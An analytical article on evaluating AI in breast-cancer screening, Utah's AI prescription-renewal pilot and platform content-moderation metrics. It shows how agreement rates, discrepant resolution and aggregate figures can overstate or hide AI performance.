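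Both percentages are minimums, because the women whose flags the panel dismissed did not have biopsies. The panel dismissed 1,800 flags raised only by the AI. Dembrower and colleagues suspect the panel leaned towards dismissal because it knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. These radiologists may have been too reluctant to follow good AI advice, whereas those in the mammography experiment described earlier followed wrong advice too readily.

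Panels elsewhere have been about as strict or somewhat less so. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on the British GEMINI study, in which an AI sent 1,345 additional cases to senior readers. They recalled 55 women, or 4%, and 11 of them had cancer. They dismissed more than half of the additional cases after looking at the women's earlier mammograms. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI to double reading for 15,356 women in Germany. The AI sent 861 extra women to the panel, which recalled 149, or 17%, and found 10 cancers.

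To learn whether panels dismiss correct flags, researchers need to know what happened to the women afterwards. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) analysed old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up. Of the 723 women with cancer, 352 were identified at the original screening, 136 had interval cancers, and 235 were identified at the next round. The researchers replaced the second reader's original verdict with that of an AI made by Google. They then had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases under each centre's usual rules. For comparison, the pairs also arbitrated the cases from the original two human readers.

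The pairs of arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The paper's detection rates imply that the AI had flagged about 105 of the 371 cancers diagnosed after screening. The arbitrators dismissed about three quarters of its correct flags on those cancers, but only about 4% of its correct flags on cancers that the original screening had found. This removed most of the AI's advantage. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%.

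The arbitrators also had good reason to be strict. The AI flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the pairs correctly overruled it 2,307 times. Including its flags on cancers that surfaced after screening, they overruled 2,400 flags and were right about 96% of the time. Had they accepted every flag, hundreds more healthy women would have had further tests for every few dozen cancers found early. But because most of the women whose flags were overruled were healthy, the 96% would have fallen only to about 95% if the arbitrators had dismissed every correct flag on the cancers that surfaced later.

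### Lower agreement with equally good results

One of the two London centres arbitrates only when its readers disagree, so its arbitration rate shows how often they agreed. Two human readers agreed on 96.1% of women, compared with 90.6% for a human reader and the AI. The number of arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158, and a manager who judged the AI by agreement alone would have rejected it.

The final decisions were no worse with the AI. After arbitration at this centre, sensitivity was 50.1% with the AI and 48.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are low because they include cancers that surfaced up to three years later. Specificity rose from 96.4% to 97.0% with the AI, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Warren and colleagues estimate that readers would spend 36% less time even with the extra arbitrations, assuming that an arbitration takes five times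 as long as an ordinary reading.

The AI produced more disagreements partly because it detected different things, and arbitrating those disagreements led to some better decisions. This result depends on skilled arbitrators. A clinic with the same agreement rate would get different results if it recalled every woman the AI flagged, or ignored every flag that a radiologist didn't share.

### What a later cancer proves

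Some tumours grow so fast that the mammogram showed nothing, so an interval cancer does not prove that a reader made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer for 82 of the women (69%), and they classed the other 37 cancers as potentially missed. A programme therefore cannot eliminate interval cancers by reading images better, and an AI that flags 40% of them may be doing well.

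A flag can also be right for the wrong reason. For example, an AI may flag a woman because of a harmless spot in her left breast, a year before she is diagnosed with cancer in her right breast. The researcher Bahl warns in a report by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that a study that scores whole examinations counts this as a success, which can inflate the AI's sensitivity. Warren and colleagues checked where the AI had placed its marks for 84 of the 93 cancers that the arbitrators dismissed. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 20, it had marked the cancer but also other areas, which may have made the warning less convincing. The arbitrators' record looks better once location counts, because a doctor who sees healthy tissue where the AI pointed has little reason to recall the woman.

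The difference was larger in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI gave an intermediate or elevated risk score to 10 of 18 mammograms that preceded an interval cancer, but marked the cancer itself in only three. Magnetic resonance imaging found half of the 18 cancers, so the mammograms may have shown little sign of them.

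Despite these weaknesses, interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, can show whether an AI detects cancers that radiologists did not find at screening. Comparison with radiologists cannot show this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, compared two versions of the same AI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update brought the AI closer to the radiologists on cancers they could already find, but did not help it find more of the cancers they had not found. An evaluation that used only screen-detected cancers would have shown a clear improvement.

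### Two large studies that counted cancers

The most favourable evidence for AI in screening comes from studies that measured how many cancers were found with and without it. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by standard double reading. With AI support, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

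*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 without it, or 82 and 93 cancers according to Lund University. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, but it did not prove that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

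Most of that rise comes from the additional cancers found at screening rather than the fall in interval cancers. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Part of the rise could therefore reflect overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have caused harm. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

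PRAIM, a German study, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate did not rise. These figures are less reliable than those from MASAI because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some preferred to use it for mammograms it had already tagged as normal. Before statistical adjustment for this, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. About 60% of the adjusted increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that does not always become invasive, so overdiagnosis is a concern here too.

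With the PRAIM software, the radiologist first read the mammogram without the AI's markings, which limits anchoring because the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the image as highly suspicious, an alert showed where to look. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts, fewer than one per 100 women, and changed their verdict after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught some.

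Disagreements in the other direction turned up cancer much less often. In the group with AI support, 8,032 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal went to a consensus discussion anyway, and 20 of those women, about one in 400, had cancer. A clinic that let the AI clear such mammograms unread would have sent all 20 home. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that under such a policy, detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would fall by 15%. Those overall results would make the 20 missed cancers easy to overlook. The researchers do not know whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts, and plan to follow those women for two to three years.

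MASAI and PRAIM are strong evidence that radiologists working with AI can find more cancers without recalling many more healthy women. Neither is evidence that the AI could safely work alone, because radiologists read every mammogram in both studies. The benefit came largely from cases in which the AI flagged something a radiologist might have missed, so it could not have been predicted from an agreement rate.

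### Good averages and hidden subgroups

Even a count of cancers combines different kinds, so it can hide failure on one of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look and behave differently, such as solid and partly solid ones. If the test set has only the broad label, an AI can score well overall while failing on a dangerous subtype. The researchers looked for such subgroups by adding finer labels to the data, searching the AI's errors for patterns, and having an algorithm group similar cases. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

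In a recent German test of the idea by Lehnen and colleagues, the AI flagged 102 of 115 cancers, compared with about 87 for the average radiologist. The AI's lead was larger for some types of cancer than for others.

| Type of cancer | AI | Average radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Luminal-A-like (usually slow-growing) | 53 of 59 | 40 of 59 |
| Other invasive cancers | 35 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Triple-negative, a subset of the row above | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

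Almost all of the AI's advantage was in luminal-A-like cancers. It had no advantage in the other invasive cancers, and it missed four of the 12 triple-negative ones, which are aggressive and harder to treat. A difference of two cancers could easily be due to chance, and these numbers leave out any cancers that all the readers missed. The results justify a larger study but don't establish that the AI is worse than radiologists at finding aggressive tumours.

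The MASAI results are reassuring on this point, since that trial used the same algorithm, according to the manufacturer. Women screened with AI support had 43 interval cancers that were not luminal A, compared with 59 in the control group. If the AI had made radiologists overlook aggressive tumours, the AI group should have had more of these cancers than the control group. But the MASAI radiologists could catch what the AI missed, so a weakness in the AI alone might not appear in the trial's results.

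Subgroups can also be defined by equipment. Warren and colleagues found that for mammograms from Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI as second reader than with two people. Siemens machines make up 16% of the machines in the English screening programme, but only 0.9% of the AI's training images came from them. This group had only 35 cancers, though, so the difference amounts to two women. Of the 29 subgroups examined, 25 had fewer than 300 cancers, even though the study began with 50,000 women.

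The researchers could check the Siemens machines because the records named the manufacturer. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that splitting results by recorded attributes cannot reveal failures caused by unrecorded image characteristics. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes a similar point about medical images in general and proposes a method for finding subgroups when the records are incomplete. Without such a method, a hospital may learn of such a failure only when the missed cancers are diagnosed as interval cancers.

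## Utah's prescription pilot and the 99.2% agreement figure

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system made by the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for its residents. Doctronic had a study in which the AI's treatment plan was compatible with a human clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But Utah had no record at the time comparable to the later diagnoses that breast-screening programmes can use to learn which reader was right.

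### How the study arrived at 99.2%

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau et al., 2025) examined 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. All eight authors own shares in Doctronic. Each patient first described the problem to the AI in a text chat, and the AI wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. GPT-4, the AI grader, compared the two notes in four ways.

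| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Treatment plans compatible | 496 of 500 (99.2%) |
| One of the AI's top four diagnoses matches the clinician's | 477 of 500 (95.4%) |
| Main diagnosis the same | 405 of 500 (81%) |
| Average similarity of the two notes | 6.1 out of 10 |

The similarity score measures how similar a physician would find the patient's condition after reading each note. On the scale that GPT-4 received, 4 to 6 means moderate differences and 7 to 9 means close alignment, so an average of 6.1 seems hard to reconcile with 99.2% agreement.

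The instructions for comparing treatment plans explain much of the gap. GPT-4 was told to count two plans as consistent if their core approach was similar, if one contained the key elements of the other plus more, or if both gave the same treatment but only one called for a confirming test first. The AI's plans in the paper's examples are long and list tests and drugs for several possible diagnoses, so they were likely to include whatever the clinician chose.

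One of those examples is a woman with a sore throat. The AI rated a virus the most likely cause, and its plan was to test for strep and give antibiotics only if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the woman for it too. GPT-4 rated the two plans compatible. The clinician's written plan mostly records going over the "plan of care from intake" with the patient. That phrase apparently refers to the AI's plan, so GPT-4 was partly comparing the AI's plan with itself.

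The instructions for comparing diagnoses were even looser. They list "leg swelling" and deep vein thrombosis as an example of a match, although deep vein thrombosis is a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. If one reviewer suspects a clot and the other records only a swollen leg, the difference may well be decisive, but GPT-4 had to count it as agreement. GPT-4 could also be too strict. It rated two plans for a man with trouble swallowing as incompatible, although both called for an endoscopy and regular use of an acid-reducing drug.

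The clinicians also received the AI's note before they met the patient. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored them. The mammography and annotation experiments described earlier demonstrate this effect. Nobody knows how much anchoring raised the 99.2% figure, because every clinician in the study received the notes. Hayat and colleagues state that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy", and they recommend testing clinicians without the notes.

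Most of the visits were for minor illnesses such as sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. If five of the 500 patients had been seriously ill, the AI and the clinicians could have had incompatible plans for four of the five and still reached 99.2% agreement. Hayat and colleagues report that none of the four incompatible pairs involved an immediate or high risk of harm. This is reassuring about those four pairs, but it is little evidence about any plans that GPT-4 wrongly passed as compatible.

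### One physician and 97 mismatches

A physician then reviewed the 97 pairs of notes in which GPT-4 had found different main diagnoses. (An 81% match leaves 95 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain the other two.) The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine. In another 36, the diagnoses were the same after all, and in 17 the physician could not tell which note was better.

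This is discrepant resolution again, and it can only raise the AI's score. Counting the 36 as matches raises diagnostic agreement from 81% to about 88%, and also counting the 35 in which the physician preferred the AI's diagnosis raises it to about 95%. The physician did not review the pairs that GPT-4 had matched, which would have included a pair like a swollen leg and a clot.

The 35-to-9 result is weak evidence that the AI was the better diagnostician. The physician could tell which notes came from the AI by their uniform style. The review also compared written notes, and clinicians who could see the AI's note often wrote only "see intake" instead of a full history, so their notes could look careless even when they had asked the right questions on video. Still, the physician found no potentially harmful AI error in any of the 97 cases, which were the first place to look for such errors.

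A study of another company's AI shows how much the definition of agreement can matter. Hayat and colleagues studied K Health's system in 461 virtual urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The AI's recommendations agreed with the physicians' in only 56.8% of visits, yet expert reviewers rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians'. The two studies covered different patients and systems, so definitions don't explain the whole 42-point gap from Doctronic's 99.2%. But a regulator who ranked the two products by agreement would have put Doctronic far ahead, without any evidence that its treatment plans were better.

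### From the study to the state's approval

The study persuaded Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Medical Economics reports that officials said the analysis helped inform their decision. Local news also reported the 99.2% figure when the state announced the pilot. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* attributed it to the company, citing a Politico report.

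Doctronic's proposal to the state is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft. The proposal presents the study as evidence of the model's "accuracy". It cites the 99.2%, the 81% and the 36.1% of mismatches in which the physician preferred the AI, but leaves out the 9.3% in which the physician preferred the clinician and the fact that the clinicians had seen the AI's notes. Doctronic did attach the full study, so officials could have read about both.

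A larger problem is that the study was about a different task. An urgent-care clinician diagnoses someone who has just fallen ill. A clinician who renews a prescription decides whether a drug the patient has taken for months or years is still safe and needed, which may depend on a recent blood test or a new diagnosis. None of the study's figures measures how well the AI makes that decision.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic partly makes up for this by starting cautiously. It covers about 190 common drugs, excludes controlled substances, and allows only renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists the "physician concordance rate" among its benchmarks but sets no minimum for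 it and does not single out dangerous renewals. It requires Doctronic to report concordance separately for requests the AI accepts and requests it denies, which is much more useful than one overall rate.

### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

Physicians' groups objected from the start. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

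The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials said the pilot already met the standard of care because several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a physician was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to help judge the system by its concordance rates and escalation figures.

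That is a good answer to the worry about patients in the first phase, but it is less help in deciding when to end that phase. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote in June that concordance rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The college wanted independent evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems, and warned that reviewing physicians may trust the AI too much. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that by July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists on the board overseeing the programme was a doctor.

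Not every critic wanted the pilot stopped. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, notes that many patients struggle to reach or afford a physician for a renewal, that physicians often do this work unpaid, and that many long-term prescriptions change little. But Mello also found that the pre-launch evidence was limited and, as of March, found no plans for an independent evaluation.

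### The first five months of data

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report its main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of requests and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

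The 91% figure leaves out more than a quarter of the requests. The table below includes all of them, with the percentages converted to counts per 1,000 requests. It assumes that "overly cautious" means the physician would have renewed the prescription immediately, and that a physician who wanted more information would not have.

| | Physician would renew at once | Physician would not renew at once | Total |
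|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI and the first physician agree on 848 of the 1,000 requests, or about 85%. They would agree on about 61% by chance, so kappa is about 0.61.

The right-hand column matters most for safety. The first physician would have held back 258 requests, and the AI would have renewed 65 of them, or 25%. This figure depends on the first assumption. If physicians who called an escalation overly cautious would still have wanted to check something before renewing, the column's total rises to 345 and the share falls to 19%. Both shares are well above the 9% that a reader would infer from the headline figure.

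The table shows how often the AI would have gone ahead where a physician paused to request more information. It doesn't show how often patients would have been harmed, since most of the 65 may have had normal laboratory results.

The 87 overly cautious escalations are the more common kind of disagreement, and the kind the company would most like to reduce. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If the AI then approved all 87, but also 30 of the 193 requests it had been right to escalate, agreement would rise from 85% to about 91%. The share of held-back requests that the AI renewed would also rise, from 25% to 37%. The state seems aware of this danger. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, it calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and adds that officials are in no hurry to reduce it.

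### From 91% to 97%

When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The second physician therefore agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases. This leaves about 22 disputed renewals per 1,000 requests and lowers the share of held-back requests that the AI would have renewed from 25% to about 10%.

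The second opinion is worth having, but the 97% is another case of discrepant resolution, in which one approval out of two is enough.

If a renewal needed both physicians' approval, 85% of the recommended renewals would pass instead of 97%, assuming that first and second physicians are equally strict on average. Each would then approve 91%. The second physician approved 6% that the first had hesitated over, so the second would have hesitated over another 6% that the first approved. Subtracting that 6% from the first physician's 91% leaves 85%.

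The same assumption supports a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Two equally strict physicians would agree on about 88% of the renewals the AI recommended, slightly less than the 91% for a physician and the AI. But the AI's verdict on all of these requests is "renew", so a system that approved every request without review would also score 91% on them. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the AI can tell which patients need a closer look, though it is fair evidence that physicians differ about renewals. The escalations are more informative about the AI's ability. The first physician held back 69% of the requests that the AI escalated, compared with 9% of those it recommended for renewal, so the AI clearly does separate riskier requests from safer ones.

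### Information that neither reviewer had

According to TechTarget, the physicians judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to collect an important fact, the physician might not know it, and the two would agree.

In a May 6 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) explains that the system checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions, which shows what a patient has received but not why a doctor has since changed the treatment. A full medical record might also show declining kidney function, a pregnancy, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office concedes that missing such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

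The office still decided not to require access to records. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline. Its main argument is that ordinary renewals often rely on no more information. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and pharmacists in most states can provide emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. A strict rule would also exclude some patients without a regular doctor, who may have the most to gain. These are reasonable grounds for running the pilot, but they don't make agreement between two reviewers with the same incomplete file a better test of safety.

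The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it wanted screening questions about bleeding before every refill, regular physician visits and current laboratory values. The 91% is an average over all the drugs, so a patient renewing vitamin D counts as much as one renewing a blood thinner.

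### The safety record so far

About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had also rated the risk of each disagreement between the AI and a physician on a published scale, and rated none higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team tested the system by attacking it and found possible weaknesses, which the office considered unlikely to harm typical users.

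This is a good record for the pilot as a whole, including the physicians who approved every renewal. It is weaker evidence of what the AI would do without them. The company's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations, and the risk ratings cover only disagreements. The sample is also small. If one recommended renewal in 200 were seriously wrong, there would be about a 29% chance that a run of 250 contained no such error.

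The state has since begun to address the first of these weaknesses. In slides for the medical board, it announced a third-party evaluation and outside validation of the reported data, and Fierce Healthcare confirms that the state had started an independent review. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal. On October 12, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still cited the 91% and 97% figures as the early data.

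### More pilots and a fixed threshold

Utah approved other systems without waiting for the review. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state added three pilots in October 2026. One covers refills, another covers care plans for pelvic floor therapy, and the third goes beyond renewing doctors' prescriptions by letting an AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne. This time the state brought in outside evaluators from the start, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

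In a separate pilot with the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce has made agreement a formal test. It requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews in advance, and above 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. A fixed threshold leaves less room for interpretation than a benchmark without a number. Neither Doctronic's 91% nor its 97% would have met either threshold.

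The threshold allows four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second, whatever they are about. If one request in 200 came from a patient for whom the drug had become dangerous, there would be one or two such patients in the first stage and about five in the second. Legion's AI could approve all of them and still pass both stages, provided it matched the physicians on nearly everything else. It could also fail by escalating ten harmless requests out of 1,000. Legion's AI must hand patients over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The state would learn more from a separate count of the patients with these conditions whom the AI failed to detect than from either threshold.

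Physicians themselves might not meet the 98% threshold. If they disagree on about 12% of renewals, as the Doctronic figures suggest, an AI as good as a typical physician would fall far short of it. Legion's pilot may involve more clear-cut requests. Otherwise, the company could reach the threshold only if its reviewers deferred to the AI or a second physician settled disagreements in the AI's favour.

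## Content moderation on large platforms

In the first half of 2025, Facebook's software removed about 19 million pieces of content in the European Union and closed about 105 million accounts. Nobody can check that many decisions one by one, so outsiders depend on the summary figures that platforms publish. These figures, such as accuracy, precision and overturn rate, measure different things.

### How a platform judges a post

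Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of software. The first limits how fast an account can act, which stops bots. The second compares new posts with a list of images, videos, links and texts that Meta has already found to break its rules. The third is AI that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule and can recognise violations it has never seen before.

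A hypothetical platform automatically removes posts that its software rates at least 95% likely to be harmful and sends those rated between 60% and 95% to a human reviewer. A post rated 40% stays up, and no reviewer sees it unless a user reports it. Lowering the 95% threshold would automatically remove more harmful posts, but also more harmless ones. Meta's software moves posts up the reviewers' queue if they could lead to serious harm or are spreading quickly.

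A user whose post was removed can appeal, and so can someone who reported a post that Meta left up. Meta decides half of these appeals within about an hour. A user who loses may be able to go to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions independently. EU users can also turn to a certified dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts disputes about both removals and posts that a platform left up (*Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, 2026).

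### What each figure compares

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of removed posts that broke the rules | Harmful posts left up |
| Overturn rate | Share of automated actions later reversed | Mistakes nobody corrected, harmful posts left up |
| Appeal success rate | Share of appeals that the user won | Everyone who didn't appeal |
| Recall (the same as sensitivity) | Share of violations that the system caught | Harmless posts removed |
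| Accuracy | Share of all cases judged correctly | Which kind of mistake the system made |

The main figure Meta publishes is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that about one in ten removals was wrong, and that less than one in 1,000 of all posts was wrongly removed. Both can be true because Meta removes less than 1% of posts.

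The second figure sounds much better, but Meta puts the quarterly total at hundreds of billions of posts, and 0.1% of even 200 billion is 200 million. Wrongful removals could also double from 0.04% of posts to 0.08%, and Meta could still truthfully report less than 0.1%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

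### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

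For the first few years, each platform chose its own indicator. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy called the results essentially meaningless and argued that platforms should publish precision and recall, which they already calculate for internal use. Since July 2025, the Commission has asked for accuracy, precision and recall in its new reporting templates. The first reports in this format came out in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for eight platforms.

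YouTube and X reported almost the same accuracy, 98.9% and 98.8%. But X reported that its systems caught 98.7% of violations, while YouTube reported 0.15% for its users' posts.

The three metrics together also reveal how common violations were among the cases each platform counted. If p is that share,

1 − accuracy = p × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The first term in the brackets is the number of missed violations per violation, and the second is the number of false alarms per violation. The last column of the table gives the value of p that solves this equation.

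| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Violations among the cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1.1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |

*The last column assumes that a platform's three figures come from the same set of cases.*

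Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although its automated systems missed almost half of the violations. Human reviewers may have caught some of those. On YouTube, a system that never flagged anything would have been 98.92% accurate, the same figure YouTube reported.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% is hard to take literally. The company reported taking about 30 million enforcement actions on its own initiative. If automated systems took most of them, a recall that low would mean that users posted more than ten billion violations in six months. An unusual definition of recall or a reporting mistake seems more likely.

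TikTok and X seem to have measured something else, since violations cannot make up 96% or 75% of everything people post. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, which is the same number as TikTok's recall. TikTok may therefore have counted only violations that somebody found. If so, a harmful video that neither the software nor a person noticed would not lower its recall.

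Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same cases, because 94% precision and 95% recall would require accuracy of at least 89%. The company may have averaged results from different systems or countries.

Changing definitions also make it hard to track one platform's accuracy over time. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, but six months later, in a new reporting format, the figure was 91.8%. A change in what TikTok counted is a more plausible explanation than a tenfold increase in its error rate. Fewer people are also checking TikTok's moderation decisions. Drecksler (2026) reports that automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's removals in the EU in the first half of 2026, and that its moderation staff there had shrunk by about 41% since October 2024.

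None of the required metrics separates decisions about death threats from decisions about adverts for fake followers. Outsiders can't easily separate them either, because some platforms put many of their decisions into an unclear "other" category. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), from the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Snapchat put 91% of its own-initiative decisions into this category, Facebook 70% and Instagram 49%.

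### Why appeals undercount mistakes

Successful appeals are the most widely available evidence of wrongful removals. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally under the DSA. That rate can't be applied to all decisions, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. The number of reversals also can't be used as the total number of mistakes, because most people never appeal.

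Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025, which cover removals by both people and software, show how much depends on who appeals.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Appealed | Restored after appeal | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 (14%) | 218,366 | 55% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,211 | 86,075 (17%) | 35,083 | 41% |
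| Spam | 10,943,611 | 389,031 (4%) | 105,829 | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 312,166 (23%) | 54,020 | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 (21%) | 22,804 | 12% |
| All removals | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 (9%) | 786,034 | 35% |

*Some appeals and restorations concern earlier removals, so the percentages are approximate.*

Facebook made about 0.8 million mistakes if every removal that nobody appealed was correct, and about 8.3 million if those removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Meta's global precision figure suggests a number in between. If one removal in ten was wrong, there were about 2.4 million mistakes, three times as many as appeals corrected. Meta cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

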